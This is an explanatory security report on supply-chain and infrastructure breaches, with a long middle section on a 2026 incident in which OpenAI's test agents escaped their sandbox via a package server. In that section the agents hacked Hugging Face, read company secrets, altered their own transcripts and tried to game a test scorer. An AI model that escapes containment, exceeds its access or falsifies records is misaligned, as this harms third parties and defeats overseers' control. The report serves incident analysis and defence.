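In the October attack, the attacker used the master key more than four months after it became public. If the key had expired after a day, it would have been useless by then, even though nobody remembered to cancel it. Expiry would also have helped the tj-actions victims, because many of the credentials in their logs would have stopped working before anyone read them.

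However, malicious code already running inside a build can use a short-lived credential before it expires, and a program like the npm worm needs only moments. Every credential also needs a short lifetime. LiteLLM had introduced short-lived credentials in its release process, but the attacker got in through an experimental platform elsewhere that still held a permanent one. A map of the kind described earlier would have shown that platform connected directly to the release process.

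### Builds without network access

A build can also run without access to outside networks. Staff download and check the components beforehand, and the build uses only those. Malicious code can still run in such a build, but it can't send out stolen credentials or fetch further instructions.

Cutting the network connection during a build would have hampered the npm worm, which needed a connection to post credentials and publish new packages. It would also have blocked the March LiteLLM malware from sending anything out of a build. It would have done less about the altered tj-actions code, which left credentials in the build's own log, where anyone could read them on public projects. The SolarWinds hackers inserted their code inside the build environment, so cutting the connection would not by itself have kept the code out of the product.

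Offline builds also don't protect the machines where the software later runs. The October LiteLLM malware started whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. If that machine has internet access, building offline only delays the theft. Offline builds also still need components from outside, which usually come through an internal package server. That server can become a way out, as it did for OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

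### Two-person approval

Requiring a second person to approve each release stops a thief with only one person's credentials. In the tj-actions case, one automated account was enough to change what thousands of projects ran. The npm worm needed only one developer's credentials to publish that developer's packages, and requiring human approval for each release would have limited its spread to the rate at which people approved them.

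An approval rule protects only the release process it applies to. In March, the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, so an approval step within LiteLLM's own process would not have applied. PyPI advises projects to make review part of publishing. At SolarWinds, a second reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the source code, because the attackers added the malicious code during the build.

Before October, LiteLLM required an engineer to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. In the week of the attack, the company relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, and let any two engineers start and approve a release. By then the attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials, and used one set to start a release and the other to approve it.

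Wang points out that the old rule might also have failed, because the attacker controlled the owner's account and could have switched the rule off. Requiring approval still has value, since strict rules on one repository blocked the attacker's first attempt and forced a more conspicuous one. Approval protects a laboratory better if at least one approver must be physically present and no single account can cancel the requirement.

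### Signed records and the SLSA levels

The remaining defence is a record of how each piece of software came to exist. The build system writes down which source it used, which process ran and what file came out, then signs the record. A user can check it before installing. The best-known standard for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which has three levels for builds, above a level 0 that requires nothing:

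- At level 1 a record exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge. It mainly helps to catch mistakes.
- At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so that anyone who changes it afterwards invalidates the signature.
- At level 3 the service also keeps builds apart from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

Checking such records would have helped most in March. The malicious LiteLLM packages had not gone through the official process, so they could not have had a valid record from it, and any computer that required one would have rejected them. The same check could have caught some packages that the npm worm published from developers' own machines. In *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier counts SLSA among the "really boring things" that developers have to do to protect important software.

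After March, LiteLLM planned to add SLSA records so that users could verify that a release came from the company. The malicious release in October did come from the company, because the attacker had made its official pipeline build from a different repository. A sufficiently detailed record might have listed the unfamiliar source, but only a user who knew which source to expect would have noticed. If the attacker had put the same code in the usual repository, even a perfect record would have looked normal, because SLSA's build levels certify how software was made, not whether its source was sound.

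SolarWinds is a harder case because the intruders controlled the build environment itself. Level 3 keeps the signing key away from the code being built, but it still depends on the build service not being compromised. An intruder who controlled the service could make it sign a record that lists the correct source and omits the code they added. SolarWinds' own fix handles this better, since three separate environments are unlikely to produce the same tampered program unless the intruder has compromised all of them. It requires roughly three times as much building, and it also doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source.

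## The 2026 escape of OpenAI's test agents through a package server

In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that OpenAI ran as a security measure, so that its test computers would not need their own internet connections. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI, the company its agents attacked and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

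### Why the sandboxes could use a package server

OpenAI turns off internet access in its sandboxes for some training and testing tasks. But an agent may still need software components that its sandbox lacks.

OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes use the package server, which ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it wanted to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

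The package server had its own internet connection, so the sandboxes had indirect access to the internet. The sandboxes were isolated only as long as the server handled nothing but packages. The agents found flaws that let them use the server for other internet requests.

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work separately, but it gave many of their sandboxes the same credential for the package server. Agents used that credential to leave files where other agents could read them, without exploiting any flaw. Separate credentials would probably have made it easier to see which agent had written what. In June, the shared credential also gave agents a starting point for obtaining administrator access to the server.

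### From the first access to the disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Days since first access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 0 | Agents reach the internet through the package server |
| 27 June | 32 | A security alert goes off, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | 39–41 | The server goes down, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 8 July | 43 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | 46–48 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
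| 19 July | 54 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 21 July | 56 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The incident began with training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the files through the package server, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

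Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents used information from the board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who later handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

By late June, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to break in through that flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator access to the package server.

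The next day a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. This looks like the clearest missed chance of the episode, because the responders had already worked out most of what was happening.

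The agents then generated so much traffic that the server went down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. They also stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, closed the route to administrator access and told JFrog about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

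Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, through a different flaw. They also found a way to leave messages without the old shared credential. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then reached the internet through the package server.

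Some agents guessed that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left public, and shared them on the message board. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

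Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and made the intrusion public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that the attacker was a system of AI agents but did not know whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn its own agents were responsible until a week after the event.

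An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the test. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies confirmed they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

The dwell time was therefore 54 days from the first unintended internet access, or 11 days from the renewed access in July. People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem during that time, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but each time the work continued or soon resumed. Hugging Face, which knew nothing about the agents beforehand, removed them in about two days.

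### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took full control of at least one server and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and messaging platform. They also took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a related hacking test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

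The agents also used other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, two of which the agents only read. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, was most concerned that the victim was a third party, not the company running the test.

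Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. They replaced a trusted component in the package server's store with their own version, which amounts to a supply-chain attack on OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool.

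The alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, so OpenAI had already detected the agents when they read the secrets at 14:43. Responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. About 700 of the agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

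About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model OpenAI used only for research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, altering about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined. But OpenAI reports that the logs its graders and monitors use were unaffected.

OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products, but it doesn't say whether the agents reached any model weights. It reports that by 23 July it had shut down the family of research models involved and locked down their weights, and that on 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed. It says it moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys.

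A company might take these steps because it feared a theft or because it wanted to make sure nobody ran the model again. Outsiders can't judge whether the agents could have reached weights without knowing what the 956 secrets opened, and OpenAI names only a few of them. The outside investigators did not examine the extent of the intrusion. No public evidence shows that the agents took any weights, but OpenAI has not publicly ruled it out.

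### Containment and cost

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut its sandboxes off from the package server and, at first, denied them all outbound access. It also disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages. It later removed the package server from the sandbox environment and rebuilt the cluster that the agents had taken over. It then introduced lasting network restrictions and new rules for alerts and shutdowns.

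OpenAI lost considerable research time because of the incident, though it has not said how much money the incident cost. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. It also paused a type of training on its newest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI attributes these measures partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of its next model.

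Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. For its own investigation, it wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the leading commercial models refused to process real attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready.

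### Why the agents kept going

The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first explanation, that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, turned out to be mostly wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But the agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

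OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

OpenAI traces this behaviour to several causes, starting with the impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, though they did not plan it that way. An agent stuck on such a task had nothing useful left to do within the rules, and OpenAI had not given it a good way to give up.

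Training had also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, gets a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. One agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took full control of the computer it was working on, used that control to change the time and got its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

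The third cause was the agents' persistence. OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working on hard problems, and it let some of the test agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Customers want persistent models, so OpenAI can't simply train them to give up sooner.

OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams using an official tool, and some had learned to cooperate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. The main model had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were both working. The failure to act in May therefore left a security hole open and probably also gave the model practice in using one.

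OpenAI worked out most of this from records of old training runs and tests. The records can show that probing increased during training, but not how much each cause contributed to the attack.

OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers, partly on purpose, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent it from measuring how well a model can hack. But OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running either, and they would not have interfered with the measurement. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved that monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

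### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover the agents behind more than 95 percent of the activity on that board. OpenAI didn't pay them but provided about $400,000 of free computing.

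OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read was from 7 July or later. This excluded the events in May, when the trouble started, and on 19 July, when agents read the 956 secrets. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The public has only OpenAI's account of all these matters.

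OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, apart from the cases they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions on wording and redactions.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading, since many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to get through. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators caught the model making mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't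 confident they would have noticed.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the board itself. Claims about what typically motivated the agents depend more heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder for others to judge how far the agents strayed from them.

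### A bad sandbox or a warning about the models

Many security specialists thought the main problem was OpenAI's test setup. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" to give sandboxed agents access to a package server of this kind. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the sandbox was "insufficient for the model". A writer for WeLiveSecurity who followed OpenAI's talk on the incident called it a human failure to control the agents, and noted that the incident had not unfolded extremely fast.

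The record supports the critics on most points. OpenAI later removed the package server from its sandboxes, as Keirstead's criticism implies it should. It had weeks to stop the agents, and on 27 June its staff considered stopping the test but decided against it. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, OpenAI had also received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

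The computer scientist Newport went further in July. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and argued that the agents had revealed nothing new, because systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers. This argument looks weaker now that OpenAI has disclosed that agents first got onto the internet in May, during training, after getting stuck on tasks as routine as filling in a spreadsheet. Agents taking ExploitGym were also instructed to use only the intended flaw in the target software, and Hugging Face was not the target.

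Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, offered Live Science a gentler version of the argument. He compared the incident to asking a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open: if the dog runs to the park for a ball, it hasn't gone rogue. Buckley is right that the record can be explained without malicious aims. But unlike the dog, one agent considered whether its actions were allowed. OpenAI quotes it reasoning that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, so the same kinds of models could have behaved better in the same sandboxes.

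OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will look for whatever holes remain. Other safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have crossed into a risk category in which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development.

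The best evidence for Cotra's view is that the agents escaped again within two days of OpenAI's repair on 6 July. The repair had closed the route to administrator access, removed the shared credential and restricted the requests that agents could make. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), although in Anthropic's case someone had left the internet connection open by mistake.

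Still, the incident doesn't show that good containment is hopeless. The agents got past a sandbox connected to a complicated server with its own internet access, not one without such a connection. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped it. Cotra's "losing battle" is a forecast about more capable agents, and nobody has yet tested it against a much stricter design.

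OpenAI also found that the models' behaviour depended heavily on how it ran them. With ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging, but a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still leave seven. Even a few agents can matter, since in July a single agent found the 14 credentials and shared them with all the others.

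The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of a failure of alignment, which seems about right. Better supervision would probably have prevented this attack, perhaps as early as May, but it would not have changed what the models tended to do when they got stuck, which takes longer to fix. OpenAI cut its sandboxes off from the package server on 20 July, the day after the alert. More than a month later, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behave.

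## Monitoring tools, support systems and building equipment

OpenAI's package server had one job, distributing software. Many other supporting systems have jobs that sound just as harmless, such as detecting broken machines, answering customers' questions or keeping a room cool. They can still end up with a great deal of access, either because the job requires it or because nobody removed it.

A monitoring tool needs permission to read data from every machine it monitors. Many of these tools also let engineers restart machines or change their settings, which requires broader permissions. The data they collect can expose passwords, because some poorly written programs record the passwords they use in their activity logs. Tools that detect intruders also need credentials, and OpenAI's agents read some of those in July 2026.

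Support desks have wide access because customers with broken systems send them any files that seem relevant. Engineers give test accounts broad permissions so that nothing blocks the test, and the accounts remain afterwards because no one is responsible for deleting them.

### Okta's support desk

Okta runs the login systems of more than 18,000 customers. Their employees sign in to Okta, which then confirms their identity to other programs. In autumn 2023 an intruder broke into Okta's customer support system and gained access to files that customers had attached to their support cases.

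Some of these were HAR files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website. They help support staff see what went wrong, but they can also contain a session token, which the browser sends to show that its user has already logged in. Anyone with a working token can act as that user without knowing the password.

In November 2023, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, published the company's findings in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*. He reported that the intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and reached files from 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from those files to take over login sessions at five of the customers.

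The intruder got in through a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thinks someone most likely obtained them by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

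The password company 1Password, an Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, one day after the intrusion began. Okta thought the most likely cause was malware or a phishing attack at 1Password. BeyondTrust, a security company that was also a customer, made a similar report on 2 October. Okta's staff searched the logs for 14 days without finding the downloads, because the support system logged access to a file differently depending on how a user reached it, and they were looking for only one type of entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta found the service account three days later and disabled it the next day.

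The dwell time was therefore about 19 days, 18 of them after the first customer had reported a problem. A laboratory's support staff should probably treat a security-minded customer's complaint as evidence of a breach in their own systems until they can rule one out.

Okta also underestimated the damage at first. Bradbury, in *October Customer Support Security Incident*, wrote that staff later recreated the reports the intruder had run and found one listing names and email addresses. The list covered nearly all of Okta's support users, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Such a list is much less useful to an attacker than a session token, but it would help a caller persuade someone to hand over a login.

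Okta blocked personal Google profiles on its work laptops and added monitoring to its support system. It also released a feature that makes administrators log in again when their network changes. This feature seems the most valuable of the changes because it makes a stolen token less useful wherever the thief found it. Tech Newsday's *Okta customers’ data exposed in support system breach* (2023) reports that Okta also advised customers to remove credentials and tokens from HAR files before sharing them.

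An AI laboratory could be on either side of a case like this, because it receives files from its customers and its engineers send files to their software vendors. An engineer who attaches an unedited recording to a support request may be giving away access to the laboratory.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

Each of the Okta tokens let the intruder act as one user. In another case that year, hackers had a Microsoft key that let them make tokens for almost anyone.

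In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individual accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major hacks, linked the group to the Chinese government.

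When a user logs in, Microsoft's login system issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can sign their own tokens and skip the login.

The stolen 2016 key was for consumer accounts, so it should have worked only on personal email. But Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one list, at customers' request, without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. The business email service therefore accepted tokens signed with the stolen consumer key, which let the hackers open essentially any mailbox on the service.

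Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had automated the replacement of its business keys but still replaced consumer keys by hand. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys. It also had no alert to warn staff that a key was getting old.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access. Its staff had written their own alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, so customers without that licence could not run the same check. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. The intrusion may have started before the first known access, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

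Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key but still didn't know when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023, Microsoft had said publicly that the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved for troubleshooting when the machine fails. The Board found that Microsoft had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realised soon after publication that its statement was inaccurate but took six months to correct it.

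Microsoft also believes that the theft was connected to an earlier break-in. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks and gave one of that company's engineers a corporate login. Microsoft thinks the engineer's device was already compromised and that Storm-0558 used it to get into Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. If the hackers took the key then, they had it for about two years before anyone noticed. But Microsoft produced no specific evidence for the connection and inferred it largely because it knew of no other break-in by the same group.

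The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its most persuasive reason is that other cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked.

Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that sign data on request without releasing the key, and now replaces the keys automatically. RAND's copy-resistant interface for model weights works on the same principle. An intruder who controls a program allowed to make requests can still get data signed, but can't take the key away and use it for years.

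Microsoft does not know how the hackers got the key, so its *Securing our future* (2025) describes these repairs as addressing the methods the company suspects they used. Microsoft's logging standard now requires teams to keep logs for at least two years. The repairs are part of a company-wide security programme that had by then taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. Most of that effort went into other things, but it gives some idea of how much work it takes to fix old systems quickly.

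### Microsoft's old test account

In late November 2023, a different group of hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments identify it as Russia's foreign intelligence service, which they also blame for the SolarWinds attack.

The account belonged to a test environment separate from the systems Microsoft's staff used for their work, and it didn't require a second proof of identity. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the hackers then found an old test application with elevated access to the corporate environment. The test account therefore gave them indirect access to the company's real email.

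The hackers read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, after about seven weeks. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that there was no evidence that the hackers had accessed source code, AI systems or customers' environments.

Microsoft (2024) revised that assessment in March, reporting that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. They were also trying to use secrets they had found, some of which customers had emailed to Microsoft. Between January and February, they had increased some of their activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold. Microsoft had still found no evidence that its customer-facing systems had been breached.

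An AI laboratory should expect the same pattern. Staff discuss systems in email and sometimes include passwords, so a thief who steals only email may be able to use it to steal other things. The laboratory then has to find and replace every credential in the stolen messages before the thief tries it.

Microsoft responded by applying its current security rules to old systems, even where this would disrupt work. It said that a team setting up the same test environment in 2024 would have had to require a second proof of identity. The environment involved in the incident predated that rule, so the statement is reassuring only about new ones.

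By April 2025 Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants, the separate environments into which its cloud service is divided. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that it has also retired 1.4 million unused applications and ended public access to more than 732,000 resources. Microsoft doesn't say what share of its unused systems these were, but the forgotten test application was probably one of many.

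### DeepSeek's open log database

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became suddenly popular in January 2025. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined its internet-facing systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without logging in. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations with the chatbot, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

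Visitors could control the database as well as read it. Wiz thought an intruder might have been able to go further into DeepSeek's systems, but for ethical reasons it did not test this. It reported the exposure to DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database to the public.

It is unclear how long the database was open. Its oldest entries dated from 6 January, though outsiders may not have been able to read them from that date. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) covered the exposure at the end of the month. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse but noted that Wiz had used only standard scanning and that others could well have found the database first.

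Nobody reported a theft of model weights, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its leading models anyway. The keys in the logs would be more dangerous for a laboratory that keeps its weights private. Closing the database doesn't cancel keys that somebody has already copied, and Wiz doesn't report whether DeepSeek replaced them.

Wiz argues that the real dangers in AI often come from basic mistakes such as this one, not from futuristic threats. Wiz sells tools for finding such mistakes, but its argument was a good one in January 2025. The argument needs some revision after the events of July 2026, when AI agents themselves broke in, although they too used credentials that people had left in public.

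### Cameras, fish tanks and server controllers

A modern building contains many small computers, in its cameras, door readers, thermostats and cooling units. Many can't run security software. They may still have their factory passwords, and the people who maintain them usually work in a different department from those who maintain the servers.

There is much less public evidence about break-ins through building equipment than through software. Okta and Microsoft published dated accounts of their own incidents, and a government panel examined one of the Microsoft cases. The two building cases that follow have unnamed victims, and neither involves model weights. The intruders in the 2013 breach of the retailer Target used a heating contractor's login, not the equipment, although people often describe the breach as a hack through the air conditioning.

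#### The Akira camera case

The better-documented case involves Akira, a ransomware group that encrypts companies' files and demands money to unlock them. The security firm S-RM helped one victim respond and described the attack in *Camera off* (2025).

The criminals got into the company through a system for remote workers and copied some of its data. They then tried to run their encryption program on a server, but the company's security software recognised and blocked it. The criminals had already scanned the network and found several webcams and a fingerprint scanner. They took over one of the webcams, which had no security software and probably too little storage to install any, and used it to encrypt files across the network. The security team was not monitoring the webcam, so it missed the unusual traffic between the webcam and a server.

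The criminals used the camera only near the end of the attack, after they had stolen the data, so retellings in which they break in through it are wrong. TechRadar's *Hackers spotted using unsecured webcam to launch cyberattack* reports that a fix for the camera's flaws was available. Patching the camera might have saved the files from encryption, but the criminals would still have been in the network with a copy of the data. The article therefore goes too far when it concludes that timely patching could have prevented the entire attack.

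S-RM doesn't say how long the criminals were inside, what the attack cost or what the victim changed afterwards. The account is credible because it comes from people who worked on the case and doesn't exaggerate the camera's role.

The case matters to a laboratory mainly because good security software on the servers was not enough. The software blocked the encryption program on the server where the criminals first tried to run it, but they then encrypted files over the network from a device that had no such software.

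#### The casino fish tank

The fish-tank story is better known but less reliable. In the usual version, hackers broke into a casino's network through an internet-connected thermometer in the lobby aquarium and stole the database of its biggest gamblers.

The story comes from Darktrace, a British company that sells software for spotting unusual network traffic. The original version, in Darktrace's *Global Threat Report 2017* (2017), is more modest and doesn't mention a database of gamblers. An unnamed North American casino had installed a fish tank with sensors that regulated its temperature, saltiness and feeding. Darktrace's software detected that the tank had sent 10 gigabytes of data to a device in Finland that no other machine at the casino had contacted.

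When SecurityWeek asked what the data was, Justin Fier, a director at Darktrace, said the company didn't know, because its software doesn't look inside files. Fier also said that the attacker had somehow got into the casino's network first and then logged in to the tank's private connection. By his account, the attacker used the tank to take data out of the network rather than to get into it.

The detail that the attackers stole a list of gamblers appeared in 2018, when Darktrace's chief executive, Nicole Eagan, told the story at a conference in London. Security Affairs' *Attackers exfiltrated a casino's high-roller list through a connected fish tank* quotes her as saying that the attackers used the thermometer to get a foothold in the network, found the database and pulled it out through the thermostat. Daily Dot also quotes Fier as saying that somebody "got into the fish tank and used it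 to move around", which seems to conflict with what he told SecurityWeek.

It isn't clear how many casinos there were. Security Affairs treats Eagan's story as a second incident, while Daily Dot treats it as a retelling of the first. Neither version names a casino.

A fish tank probably did send 10 gigabytes to Finland. The claim about the gamblers' database comes only from one executive's talk, and it conflicts with the company's earlier statement that it didn't know what the data was. The story can illustrate what a small device can do on a network, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. RAND assumed that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so 10 gigabytes would be at most about one percent of them.

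According to the original report, the casino had tried to isolate the tank by giving it a separate private connection, but the tank still occasionally communicated with company devices.

#### Controllers inside the servers

Most servers in a data centre contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller, which sits closer to the weights than any camera. It has its own processor and usually its own network connection, and it works even when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it to restart a frozen machine, see what would be on its screen or reinstall its operating system without walking to the rack.

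Someone who takes over a server's management controller, a small computer inside the server, can control the server itself. Security software on the server doesn't help much, because the controller runs separately from the operating system and can replace that system. A map of what can reach the weights needs an entry for each controller, linked to its server, and an entry for each account that can log in to the controller. Administrators often give thousands of controllers the same password for convenience, so that one password gives access to all the machines.

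What these controllers can do by design seems reason enough to guard them, even without a famous breach. A laboratory can't easily do without them, because it would have to send a technician to the data centre whenever a server froze.

### Defences that fit the cases

#### Removing secrets from logs and support files

Secrets stored in the wrong place made three of these cases worse: tokens in Okta's support files, keys in DeepSeek's logs and credentials in Microsoft's email. The most reliable remedy is to write programs that never record secrets. The next best is to filter secrets out before storing the file. Filters work well on keys with a recognisable format but badly on passwords typed in the middle of a sentence.

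Okta's advice to clean HAR files before sending them is sound, but it relies on customers to do this while they are dealing with a problem. A support desk can clean each file automatically when it arrives and delete it when the case closes.

Some secrets will leak, so it also helps to make them less useful to a thief. A new Okta feature ties Okta administrators' sessions to a network. Microsoft has similarly restricted 4.4 million accounts that belong to programs, so they work only from specific network locations.

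#### Expiry of unused accounts and old keys

If Microsoft had deleted the test account when testing ended, the hackers couldn't have used it. Microsoft now advises organisations to review the permissions of every account, especially those that nobody recognises or uses.

Accounts and signing keys need different expiry rules. A lab can automatically disable an account unused for, say, 90 days, and disabling it before deleting it makes mistakes easy to reverse. A signing key needs a fixed end date because it may be in use every day and never trigger an inactivity rule. An account also has to close on the day its owner leaves. Darktrace's 2017 report describes an attempted theft of data from an Asian hotel chain through the account of an employee who had left too recently for a 90-day rule to have disabled it.
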